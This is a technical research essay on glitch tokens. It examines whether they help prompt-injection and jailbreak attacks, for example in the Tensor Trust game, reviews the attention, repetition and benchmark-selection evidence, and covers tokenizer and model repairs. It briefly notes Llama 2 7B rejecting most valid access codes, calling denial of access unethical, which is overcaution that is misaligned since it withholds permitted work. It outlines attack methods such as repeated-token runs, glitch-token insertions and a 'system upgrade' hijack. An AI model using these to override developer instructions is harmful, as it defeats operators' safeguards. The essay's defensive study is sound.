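If the model had given real priority to system messages, the game's arrangement should have done better than one with only user messages. It did slightly worse, though each rate is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way. The low rates are weak evidence on their own, because the attacks were already known to work. The model was certainly reading the defences, since it still accepted the correct access code 86% to 99% of the time.

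The model apparently treated the defence and the attack as competing instructions with similar priority, so an attacker only had to make the defender's text seem a little less relevant.

### Disturbed attention

A model draws on earlier text through attention. At each position, it scores that position and every earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula as for next-token probabilities. It mixes in information from each position in proportion to its weight. Since a position can't draw on later ones, a glitch token in the attack can't change how the model processes the opening text before it, only how later positions use that text. It can affect the closing text more directly, because positions there can draw on the glitch token.

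Suppose the instructions take up 60 tokens, each with a score of 1. A normal token in the attack that also scores 1 gets 1/61 of the weight, or 1.6%. If a glitch token's odd embedding gives it a score of 6, it gets

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 60e) = 71%

and the instructions have to share the other 29%. These numbers are invented. An untrained embedding could just as well lead to a very low score, and then the model would simply pass over the token. Real models also calculate many sets of weights side by side, in parts called attention heads, and they need not all go wrong together.

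Zhang and colleagues measured such disturbances in open models. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat 6,425 prompts with glitch tokens and as many with normal tokens, each asking the model to repeat the token. The attention weights for normal tokens clustered at low values, while those for glitch tokens spread irregularly. The values from the MLP layers clustered densely for normal tokens and scattered widely for glitch tokens. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, they were around 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

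The shifts are large, at least in the attention heads that Zhang and colleagues chose to plot, but they don't show that the model neglected the rest of the prompt. The plots don't show which position received the extra weight. In Llama 2, the differences were also greatest in late layers (19 to 31). By then the model is settling on its next word, so a model about to write the wrong word would look different from one about to write the right word, whatever the cause.

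An error in the late layers can also make an answer wrong after the model has read the prompt correctly. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small open models to count ten copies of the word "apple". Three gave a wrong number, but a simple linear formula could recover the correct count from their internal values, even at the layers where the wrong answer took over. An MLP block 85% to 93% of the way through each model had overwritten the count.

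Tang and colleagues tested more directly whether a glitch token stops a model from reading the words around it, and found that it made practically no difference. They gave each of three models 500 sentences containing a glitch token and asked a question about the ordinary words beside it. Llama-3.1-70B answered 91.6% correctly with the glitch token and 91.8% when ordinary tokens with the same letters replaced it. Mistral-7B and Qwen3.8-27B each scored 0.2 percentage points lower after the replacement.

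In another test, the replacement reduced the error in predicting the next 32 tokens by an average of 3.8% across ten models. Even this small improvement may only mean that the models now recognised the word and could predict what came next.

Tang and colleagues' result is fairly strong evidence against the idea that one glitch token scrambles a whole prompt, but it is weaker evidence about the attacks in Tensor Trust. They used one copy of the token in a natural sentence, and nothing in that sentence competed with an instruction. Their glitch tokens also include many that cause errors only in spelling or length tasks. The worst tokens, or several copies in a row, could disrupt the model more.

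### A false ending

The idea of a break or an ending goes back to Fell, who guessed that ChatGPT's replies stopped at unspeakable tokens because the model was writing a special token that marks the beginning or end of a sequence. Developers commonly put such a marker between unrelated documents in the training text, so a model learns that the text before the marker is of little use for predicting the text after it. If GPT-3.5 Turbo also treated "artisanlib" as an ending when reading it, that could explain why the model ignored the opening text.

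But Fell's observation is about what the model writes, while the attack depends on how it reads the token. The model gives an unspeakable token a very low score, so it has to write something else, and the end marker may be the next best option. The reply would then break off even if the model had read the token as a harmless unknown word.

A false ending would also explain only part of what Toyer and colleagues describe. The closing text comes after the attack and just before the reply, so if the glitch tokens acted as a break in the attack, the model would treat the closing text as its whole prompt and should follow it more closely. Yet Toyer and colleagues report that the model sometimes ignored it. A disturbance fits that better, because the model processes the closing text with the glitch tokens already in its context.

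### Long runs of repeated text

Of the three, only repetition has direct evidence that it can make GPT-3.5 drop earlier text. In *Don't you (forget NLP)*, Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023) describe experiments at Dropbox, a file-storage company that was checking OpenAI's models before using them in its products. They asked GPT-3.5 to name the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and then to explain the meaning of life, with a run of control characters between the two questions. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) repeated the test with an ordinary word, on a version of the model that accepted longer prompts.

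| Text between the questions | Copies | Did the model answer the first question? |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage return | 1 | Yes |
| Carriage return | 350 | No |
| Backspace character | 4,000 | Yes |
| Backspace written out as a backslash and "b" | 450 | No |
| " dog" | 16,000 | No |

Breitenbach and Wood concluded that repeating tokens caused the model to ignore its instructions, and that control characters were not essential. Repeating " dog" also worked, and " dog" is about as well trained as a token can be, so the effect doesn't need a glitch token. But it does depend on which token is repeated, since 4,000 real backspace characters did nothing.

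The Dropbox team also tested whether repetition could defeat an instruction. Their prompt told GPT-3.5 to answer only from a supplied text, which read "Hello, this is a test.", and otherwise to say that it did not know. A run of written-out backspaces and a question followed. Asked about the film *Tron*, the model still declined to answer after 331 backspaces but named the film after 587. Asked about the meaning of life, it began answering somewhere between 1,355 and 2,379 backspaces. After 3,831, it failed to respond to the question as well, reciting digits of pi when asked for the first 100 words of its prompt.

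*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on open models. Language models usually give a lot of attention to the first token of a sequence, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks this token, and one or two units in a later layer respond by adding very large values, which attract attention from then on. The first layer can identify the opening token because it has only itself to attend to. In a long run of identical tokens, each position has almost nothing but copies of itself to attend to, so the layer marks those too.

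Yona and colleagues also prove that if the text before the run stays fixed while the run grows, the model's internal values at the last copy approach those for a single copy with nothing before it, so the earlier text loses its influence. The attention example above shows why. If 350 copies of an ordinary token follow 60 tokens of instructions and every token has the same score, the copies get 350/410 of the weight, or about 85%.

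If the same thing happened in GPT-3.5, a long run of repeated tokens would work by looking like the start of a new text, so repetition and a false break would not be competing explanations. Breitenbach and Wood's later experiments fit this. After 2,048 copies of " jq_THREADS", GPT-3.5 began reproducing the documentation of jq, a small program for handling data, as though a new text had begun.

The difficulty with this explanation is that the sample "artisanlib" attack uses only five copies. Yona and colleagues needed 450 repeats in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some tokens, such as "dust", never produced the effect in Llama 2. The threshold can be much lower, as another open model, Pythia 12B, began producing text about 3D printing after 50 copies of "as", but that is still ten times the number in the attack. In the attention example, five ordinary copies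 would get less than 8% of the weight.

Venkatesh's ten copies of "apple" didn't make the models ignore their instructions either. All five still answered with a number, even when it was wrong. Attention within the list was almost uniform and barely changed when "banana" replaced one "apple". But that measurement left out the instructions, so it can't show whether the list drew attention away from them.

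Repetition therefore explains some attacks in Tensor Trust better than others. The game's length limit left room for the 350 carriage returns that made GPT-3.5 skip a question, so repetition alone may have been enough for the players who filled their attacks with brackets or "ö". Five copies of "artisanlib" probably worked in some other way, if they worked at all. Perhaps a glitch token can trigger the same false start with far fewer copies, but the published examples from Yona and colleagues use only ordinary words and pieces of words.

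### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by placing instructions before strange text and a competing request after it. The table gives the predictions in their simplest form.

| Test | The token disturbs the computation | The model sees an ending | Repetition does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the glitch token | Some effect | Full effect | No effect |
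| Hundreds of copies of an ordinary token | Little effect | Little effect | Full effect |
| A long run of nonsense built from well-trained tokens | Little effect | Little effect | Full effect if strangeness or repetition is enough |
| Many copies of the same letters, fed in as ordinary tokens | Little effect | Little effect | Full effect |
| Questions about text after the glitch token | More mistakes | Normal answers | Mostly normal answers |

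The Dropbox experiments already provide the second row's result for GPT-3.5, but they don't show whether a glitch token can have the same effect with fewer copies. If five copies of "artisanlib" are enough but " dog" takes several hundred, repetition alone can't be the reason.

Replacing a glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same letters requires an open model, where a researcher can enter token numbers directly. Tang and colleagues made this kind of replacement for their reading test, and it also made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that contained glitch tokens. But refusing such requests depends on safety training, and a model might fail to refuse while still reading every word of an earlier instruction. To test whether glitch tokens make a model ignore its instructions, a researcher would need to give it a harmless instruction, such as "answer only in French",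 and count how often it fails to comply. The researcher would also have to account for length, since several ordinary tokens replace each glitch token.

Comparing different glitch tokens could help show whether they work by disturbing the model or by acting as a false ending. If the model treats a glitch token as an ending, the tokens on Fell's list that cut replies short should make better attacks than the "polysemantic" ones. If any untrained embedding can cause the disturbance, the two groups should work about equally well.

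The released Tensor Trust records could also be used to test whether the glitch token hid only the text before it on GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. Some defenders put the access code in the opening text and others put it in the closing text. If the token hid only what came before it, attacks with "artisanlib" should have extracted codes from closing texts much more often than from opening texts. The results would need to be compared with those of other attacks, because text in one position may be easier to extract even without the token.

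## Do glitch tokens help attackers across model versions?

A glitch token depends on one vocabulary and one model's training, so an attack that relies on it may fail against the next model. Toyer and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they turned the players' attacks into a test and ran it on nine models. Hijacking attacks failed 18.4% of the time against gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the snapshot behind the game, and 84.3% of the time against gpt-4-0613. They speculate that GPT-4 did better partly because it resists known weaknesses of GPT-3.5, such as artisanlib and role-play. They may be right, but these scores can't establish it because of how the attacks were selected.

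### Scores for nine models

The test contains 775 hijacking attacks and 569 extraction attacks, each paired with a defence. A model could resist all of them by refusing everything, so Toyer and colleagues also measured how often it accepted the correct access code. The table gives the acceptance rates from the hijacking part. Toyer and colleagues used the three models marked "reference" to select the attacks.

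| Model | Hijacking robustness rate | Correct codes accepted | Extraction attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 (reference) | 18.4% | 89.2% | 12.3% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 (reference) | 45.9% | 77.6% | 42.1% |
| PaLM 2 (reference) | 10.2% | 89.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% |
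| Llama 2 13B chat | 49.4% | 27.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.1% | 63.7% | 33.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25% in the earlier comparison of message types, but that comparison used only 100 of the attacks, and the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the scores have little to do with resisting attacks. Llama 2 7B has the second-highest hijacking robustness rate, but it also rejected four-fifths of the correct codes. It once responded that denying someone access because of their answer to a question would be unethical. When a defence began by calling the model the "Fortress-X Online Security System", Claude Instant responded that it was just a chatbot named Claude. A model that doesn't play its assigned role is harder to trick with a role-play attack, whatever its tokenizer. GPT-4's lead is more convincing because the model also accepted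 most of the correct codes.

### How the selection affects the comparison

Toyer and colleagues started with 1,586 suspected hijacks that players had written for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired these at random with defences that worked on at least two of the three reference models. They kept a pair only if the attack succeeded against at least two of those models, then removed unsuitable pairs by hand.

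An attack that worked only on GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore could not enter the test. It also had to work on Anthropic's Claude Instant or Google's PaLM 2, whose companies built their own tokenizers. If an attack worked only because "artisanlib" was an under-trained token in cl100k_base, the filter would have removed it. An attack that combined the token with a role-play could survive, but only if the text as a whole also worked on one of the other companies' models. The filter thus tends to remove the attacks that would show whether GPT-4 had lost a weakness specific to GPT-3.5.

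About 25.5% of the surviving attacks must have worked against all three reference models, because each attack failed against at most one of them and the models' robustness rates add up to 74.5%.

The filter also makes GPT-3.5 Turbo look weaker than it is. Suppose that four models are equally robust, and that each falls for 10% of attacks, independently of the others. Three of them serve as reference models. The chance that an attack fools at least two of the three is

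3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

and the chance that it fools one particular reference model and at least one of the other two is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9%

About 68% (1.9/2.8) of the attacks that pass the filter therefore succeed against each reference model. Its robustness rate is 32%, while the fourth model's is still 90%. The gap is similar to the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, although the four models here are equally robust. In reality, an attack that succeeds against one model is more likely to succeed against another, so the distortion must be smaller than in this example, but it still favours GPT-4.

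Comparing GPT-4 with the other models outside the filter is fairer. Claude 2.0 and the four Llama models resisted between 41% and 66% of the hijacking attacks, and all accepted fewer correct codes than GPT-4. So GPT-4 was probably more robust than other models of its time, but this comparison doesn't show that artisanlib contributed to this.

A rough calculation suggests that the token can explain only a small part of the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The gap is 65.9 percentage points, or about 511 of the 775 attacks. Before the filter, Toyer and colleagues counted 83 successful texts in the artisanlib group, which covered both hijacking and extraction. Even if all 83 were hijacks, they would be 5.2% of the 1,586. At the same share, the final test would include about 41 such attacks. Even if all of them fooled GPT-3.5 Turbo and failed against GPT-4, they would account for only about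 5 of the 66 points.

The true number could be lower because of the filter, or higher because the 83 leave out attacks in which artisanlib played only a minor part. Toyer and colleagues don't give the number for the final test, but they released the test, so anyone could find it by searching the 775 attacks for the string. Anyone could then easily compare the two models' results on those attacks with their results on the rest.

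### What carries over to another model

The same string is a glitch token in another model only if that model's tokenizer turns it into a single token and the model had little training on that token. The table applies these conditions to "artisanlib".

| Target model | Is the string a single token? | Is the token under-trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Another GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Plausibly |
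| GPT-4o or a later OpenAI model | Only if it is an entry in the newer vocabulary | Depends on the new training text |
| Another company's model that extends cl100k_base | Yes, if the company kept the entry | Plausibly |
| A model with an unrelated tokenizer | Probably not | Does not apply if the string is split |

The evidence for GPT-3.5 Turbo spans two snapshots. Fell classed "artisanlib" as unspeakable in May 2023, before the June snapshot existed, and the players used it against the June snapshot. If OpenAI made the later snapshots by training the same model further, the token's embedding would have changed very little, because training doesn't correct the embedding of a token that isn't in the input. The "useRal" crash also suggests that glitch tokens persisted, since GPT-3.5 was still mishandling tokens from Fell's list in January 2024.

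A token can remain a glitch token in a new snapshot but become useless in an attack. OpenAI could train the model to follow the system message more closely without training it on the string "artisanlib". The model would still be unable to repeat the token, but the attacker's request would be less likely to succeed. Outsiders can no longer test this, because all the main GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots have passed their shutdown dates.

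GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo use the same token number for "artisanlib", but each model has its own embeddings. Many tokens, including several from Fell's list, fail in both models, so GPT-4 may well have had trouble with this one too. It may also have learned the token from different training text, or from fewer examples. GPT-4 handled "useRal" more normally than GPT-3.5 did, so the two models can treat the same token differently.

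If GPT-4o and its successors split "artisanlib" into ordinary tokens, the old attack might still work because its text is odd or repetitive, but not because of this glitch token. If the string is still a single token for them, asking them to repeat it would test whether it is still a glitch token.

Even a failure to repeat a glitch token would not show that the token helps an attacker. The language-model security scanner garak has a glitch-token test whose stated goal is to make the model "fail to repeat a word". A model can fail this test and still follow its developer's instructions. The test's list includes " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", which come from the GPT-2 vocabulary. A model whose tokenizer splits these old strings can pass even if its own vocabulary contains other glitch tokens.

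### Newer models and the old attacks

OpenAI has since trained models to resist prompt injection. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's message, then text from tools such as web search.

They trained the model on two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions agree. They split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts in messages with different priorities, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-priority instruction conflicts with a higher-priority one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if it could not continue.

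The control was a GPT-3.5 Turbo model with similar fine-tuning but none of these examples. The trained model was more robust in all the main tests, by up to 63%. The tests included hijacking attacks from Tensor Trust. In one attack, the defence has the model play a monkey that talks only about sport climbing, and the attacker announces a "system upgrade" and demands access. The control model granted it, while the trained model replied that it just wanted to talk about sport climbing.

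Both models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the change in robustness came from training on priorities, not from a new vocabulary. GPT-4 could have done better in 2023 for a similar reason. If so, "artisanlib" could still be as much of a glitch token in GPT-4 as in GPT-3.5, despite GPT-4's higher score.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, extended this work to GPT-5-Mini, a newer OpenAI model. Their training tasks give the model a simple rule, such as not revealing a PIN, and a short program checks whether the reply obeys it. A second model writes a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then revises it based on the result, within a limited number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then learns from the resulting attacks. The trained version appears in the table as GPT-5-Mini-R, the name Guo and colleagues use.

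| Tensor Trust test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted, defence in the system message | 86% | 94% |
| Attacks resisted, defence in the developer message | 76% | 91% |
| Harmless versions handled correctly | 91% | 90% |

(OpenAI's newer models have a separate developer message, which ranks just below the system message.) For the tasks in the last row, Guo and colleagues changed the rules to allow the user's request. The trained model did almost as well on these tasks as it had before training, so it didn't just learn to refuse anything about passwords.

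GPT-5-Mini's 86% and GPT-4's 84.3% come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much the models have improved. Toyer and colleagues sent the closing part of the defence as a user message, with the same priority as the attack, while Guo and colleagues tested conflicts between messages with different priorities. Changing only the placement of the defence shifted GPT-5-Mini's score by ten points.

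A high score can also come from a general tendency to refuse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports about 91% robustness on Tensor Trust for a model trained with its method. The paper attributes this score to the model's harshness in a different test, where it refused 99% of unsafe requests. Every Tensor Trust prompt in the test is an attack, so refusing too often doesn't lower the score.

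The newer results give overall scores across all attacks, which can hide a weakness to one kind. If attacks with "artisanlib" made up 5% of a test and all of them succeeded, a model that resisted everything else would still score 95%. Conversely, GPT-5-Mini might resist every attack with the token and fail on 14% of the test because of role-play and other tricks.

Attacks from 2023 are also a limited test of newer models. The players chose a token from GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary, whereas GPT-5's known glitch tokens come from the newer o200k_base. An attacker today would look for tokens that the current model can't handle, such as the Abkhaz word that GPT-5 replaced with a Malayalam one. A model could resist every old attack with "artisanlib" because it now reads the string normally, and still be vulnerable to a new token.

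People who can adapt their attacks find weaknesses that a fixed test misses. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack GPT-5-Mini on tasks from the study's own training set, with bounties that were usually $510 per target. The workers broke 36.2% of their tasks with the original model, averaging about 33 attempts per task, and 11.7% with the trained one, averaging about 52. These figures cover every technique the workers used, so they don't show whether glitch tokens helped. But an attacker who can make dozens of attempts could easily try a few glitch tokens.

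Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, rewarding the attacker whenever GPT-5-Mini-R broke a rule. The attacker's success rate started low but rose during training. Searching the successful attacks for tokens that GPT-5-Mini-R can't repeat would help show whether an attacker discovers glitch tokens without being told about them.

### Harmful requests that contain a glitch token

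The most direct recent experiments on glitch tokens and safety test whether a model will answer a harmful request that its safety training should make it refuse. Wallace and colleagues call such attacks jailbreaks and note that they often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. These experiments don't measure prompt injection, the kind of attack used in Tensor Trust. There, the attacker tries to make the model say the harmless words "access granted" by overriding the developer's rule for when to say them.

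In the *GlitchPatch* paper, Tang and colleagues gave each of three models 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a glitch token chosen at random from those they had found in that model. They had another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judge the replies. They repeated the test after applying GlitchPatch, which replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, and after applying GlitchEdit, which changes the token's embedding.

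| Model | Unsafe replies, original model | With GlitchPatch | With GlitchEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 9.2% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% | 8.8% |

Tang and colleagues don't report how often the models answered the same harmful requests without a glitch token. The 23.4% is therefore hard to interpret, because a model may answer some harmful requests anyway. The comparison before and after repair is more informative. GlitchPatch leaves the letters of the request unchanged, yet the share of unsafe replies fell by 17.3 percentage points on average, a drop far too large to be due to chance with 1,000 requests per model.

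GlitchPatch also makes the request slightly longer, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop in unsafe replies. GlitchEdit keeps the single token and mixes its embedding with those of nearby normal tokens, and it reduced unsafe replies almost as much. The original token's embedding therefore seems to matter, at least in these models.

The 6.1% after repair is not a substitute for the missing control, because GlitchPatch doesn't repair every token. Its overall repair rates are 81.5% for Mistral-7B, 87.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and 91.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Suppose that these rates also hold for the tokens in the harmful requests, and that requests with an unrepaired token produce unsafe replies as often as before. For Mistral-7B, the unrepaired tokens would then account for

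(1 − 0.815) × 30.9% = 5.7%

of all requests. The remaining 3.5% would come from the repaired ones, which is an unsafe rate of about 4.3% among those. The same calculation gives 2.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. These are guesses at how often the models would answer the requests without a working glitch token.

Errors by the judge also make such low rates uncertain. It agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100 replies, so its mistakes could account for a good part of the few remaining unsafe replies. They are much less likely to explain the large drop, unless the strange output that glitch tokens can cause biased the judge.

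This experiment uses the broad definition of a glitch token. Only 49% of Mistral-7B's glitch tokens failed repetition, compared with 57% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 63% of Llama-3.1-70B's. If the tokens that a model can't repeat cause most of the unsafe replies, a typical one must have a larger effect than the average unsafe rates suggest. Separate unsafe rates for tokens that failed repetition and tokens that failed only the length task would help test this.

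### The earlier GlitchEdit experiment

The experiment follows the protocol of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, in which Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit. In that paper, the unsafe rate averaged 96.36% before the GlitchEdit repair and 2.87% after it.

The later experiment confirms the direction of that result, but its starting rate of 23.4% is only about a quarter as high. Different models may explain some of the difference, but the choice of tokens and prompts probably matters more, since a token picked at random will usually have less effect than one picked because it works well. GlitchEdit removed 62% of the unsafe replies in the later test, compared with 97% in the earlier one. The higher starting rate may be more relevant to an attacker who can try many tokens and keep the best, while the lower one is probably closer for a user who happens to type a glitch token, although most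 such users aren't making harmful requests.

Tang and colleagues also report in the earlier paper that the tokens cause unsafe behaviour across model families, tokenizers and commercial systems, and affect moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. They disclosed the findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

If a glitch token works because one model never learned its embedding, it is surprising that it would work on a model whose tokenizer splits the string. In GlitchPatch, splitting the string within a single model removed most of the unsafe replies, which makes this more puzzling. One possible explanation is that the two models share under-trained tokens, as some models from different companies do. Another is that some of these strings confuse models because they look strange. The attack would then carry over, but it would be misleading to call it a glitch-token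 attack on the second model.

### From jailbreaks to prompt injection

Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injection are related. Wallace and colleagues' model became more than 30% more robust to jailbreaks, although they used none in training. Guo and colleagues wrote safety rules into the system message, so that a harmful request conflicted with an instruction in the prompt as well as with the model's safety training. Their training reduced unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7%.

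Something that weakens refusals might therefore also weaken a developer's instructions, but the unsafe-reply experiments don't test this. A glitch token might make a harmful request look less like the ones in safety training, so that the model fails to recognise it as harmful. That would not help an attacker in Tensor Trust, where there is no harmful request to recognise.

To test whether a glitch token's help with prompt injection carries over between models, researchers could use two open models with different tokenizers. One could be gpt-oss, which has almost the same vocabulary as OpenAI's recent closed models, and the other a model that uses cl100k_base. They would choose two strings, each of which is a glitch token in one model and splits into ordinary tokens in the other, and add each string to the same prompt injection attacks. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

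| Added to the attack | Success against the cl100k_base model | Success against gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10% |
| A string that is a glitch token only in the cl100k_base model | 35% | 11% |
| A string that is a glitch token only in gpt-oss | 21% | 24% |

In this example, each string helps only against the model in which it is a glitch token. If both strings helped against both models, their strange appearance would explain the effect better than their being glitch tokens. The two models can differ in robustness because each is compared with its own result in the first row.

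## How can glitch tokens be repaired or kept out?

The options for dealing with a glitch token depend on how much of the system someone controls. A developer can keep bad entries out of the vocabulary before training. After training, someone with access to the weights can change how the model processes a glitch token, and someone who runs the model can feed it other tokens that spell the same text. An application builder who only sends text to another company's model can change little except the text.

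### Choosing the tokenizer's text

Glitch tokens mostly come from a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, so the obvious precaution is to use the same text for both. GPT-NeoX's developers did this, and their model had far fewer under-trained tokens than OLMo, which borrowed the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists LLaMA's tokenizer as trained on LLaMA's own training data. Llama 2 kept that tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in its 7B version.

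Glitch tokens can still appear when the tokenizer's training text only partly overlaps with the model's. GPT-3 inherited GPT-2's tokenizer, and its training data included the text used to build that tokenizer along with several other collections, but it still failed on " SolidGoldMagikarp" and similar tokens. Using the same text for both is also less convenient, because the developer has to settle the training text first and can't simply borrow a tokenizer.

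Building a tokenizer from a small sample of a model's training text can also produce bad tokens. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) built tokenizers for program code from 36,052 files, a random 0.25% of the text they then used to train small models. With ordinary BPE, 640 of the 646 most suspicious tokens failed Land and Bartolo's repetition test. A repetitive file in such a sample takes up 400 times the share it has in the full text. One failing token, "chordie", came from a single collection of guitar software.

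The proposed remedy, Source-Attributed BPE, multiplies the frequency of each pair of tokens by the logarithm of the number of code repositories (projects) that contain the pair. A pair that occurs 50,000 times in one repository scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, while a pair that occurs 1,000 times across 500 repositories scores about 6,200. Some versions also consider how many programming languages the pair appears in.

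| How the tokenizer chooses merges | Tokens that failed, of 646 tested | Bytes of text per token |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 3.623 |
| Frequency, skipping pairs found in fewer than four languages | 52 | 3.623 |
| Frequency × log of repositories | 72 | 3.643 |
| Frequency × log of repositories × languages | 44 | 3.642 |

The improvement has almost no drawbacks. The tokens cover slightly more text on average, and the finished tokenizer splits text by the same procedure as before. But the models had only 100 million parameters, and the text was all program code. For ordinary language, a developer would have to count something else, such as books or websites.

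### Leaving out leftover fragments

Many of the remaining failures were fragments of common words, such as "trieve" from "retrieve". *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) introduced Picky BPE, which removes such fragments while building the vocabulary. After each merge, it calculates what share of a token's occurrences went into the new, longer token. If the share reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9, it deletes the shorter token.

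In the toy example with "karp", the last merge uses four of the five occurrences of "arp", a share of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.9, "arp" stays in the vocabulary because "carp" still uses it. At a threshold of 0.8, "arp" is removed and "carp" splits into "c", "ar" and "p".

In an English–German vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, Picky BPE removed 160 tokens at a threshold of 0.9 and 805 at 0.6. More useful tokens replaced them, so the test text needed slightly fewer tokens. Models trained with Picky BPE generally translated about as well as those trained with ordinary BPE, or slightly better. Most of the deleted tokens were rare and had short embeddings, which suggests under-training, but the experiments did not include a repetition test.

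The main drawback is that the tokenizer becomes more complicated, because it has to replay the deletions as well as the merges in their original order. In a later test by Chizhov and colleagues, Picky BPE took about 135 times as long as ordinary BPE to tokenize the same text, although they note that the difference depends on the software. A low threshold may also delete useful tokens.

*Scaffold-BPE* (2024) describes a gentler version, in which the tokenizer uses the fragments as temporary steps towards longer tokens but leaves them out of the model's vocabulary. Deleting rare tokens from a finished tokenizer is cruder. In one experiment that Chizhov and colleagues cite, it could increase the number of tokens in a text by 13% or more.

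Developers who add a language to an existing model can create new under-trained tokens. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compares two ways of adding Estonian tokens to the Llama 3 tokenizer. Copying them from a separate Estonian tokenizer left noticeably more under-trained tokens than continuing the original tokenizer's merge training on Estonian text.

### Varying how text is split

Another option is BPE-dropout, which keeps the vocabulary but varies how the tokenizer splits the training text. It skips some merges at random, so a word such as "Infrastructure" sometimes reaches the model in pieces, and a fragment like "rastructure" gets some training. Chizhov and colleagues write that this helps with rare tokens, but they give no figures for glitch tokens. BPE-dropout can't help with a string that never appears in the training text, and skipping merges produces more tokens, so training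 takes more compute.

### Repairs inside the model

Once the model exists, retraining it with a better tokenizer is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to repair single tokens.

GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues also use for detection, corrects the model's intermediate values. It runs a sample of normal tokens through the model and records which units in the MLP blocks are active for more than 99% of them and which are never active. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber adds β to the values of units that should be active and divides the values of those that should be inactive by α. With β = 1.5 and α = 4, a value of 0.3 in a unit that should be active becomes 1.8, and a value of 3.2 in a unit that should be inactive becomes 0.8.

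These fixed values repaired 36.79% of glitch tokens on average across five models. Values calculated for each model repaired 50.06%. The correction makes a glitch token look more like a typical normal token but adds no information about which token it is, which may be why half the failures remained.

The correction can also harm other abilities. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 41.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 repetition exercises did far more damage, lowering the score to 22.9%. In later tests by Fan and colleagues, GlitchProber barely changed most scores but cut Yi-6B-Chat's mathematics score from 40.71 to 11.22.

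GlitchEdit, as described by Tang and colleagues, repairs a glitch token by changing its entry in the embedding table. It mixes the token's embedding with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens, tries different proportions, and keeps a mixture only if the model's behaviour improves. For example, if the token's embedding is (0.01, 0.00) and its neighbours average (0.60, −0.40), a mixture of 30% the old embedding and 70% the neighbours' average gives (0.423, −0.28), which is much more like the inputs the model learned to process. The edit needs no training and does not slow the model down.

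The risk is greatest in models with tied embeddings, which use the same vector for a token's input and output. An edit that helps the model process the token as input also changes how likely the model is to output it. The token may also take on some of its neighbours' meaning.

GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trained module. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces each large table of changes with the product of two thin ones. In Llama 2 7B, changing one MLP table directly would mean adjusting about 45 million numbers, while the two thin tables contain about 60,000. For a weight table W, the model uses

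W + λ (α/r) AB

where A and B are the thin tables, r is their shared narrow dimension (4 here) and α is a scaling factor. The gate λ is 1 if the input contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the original model handles all other inputs unchanged.

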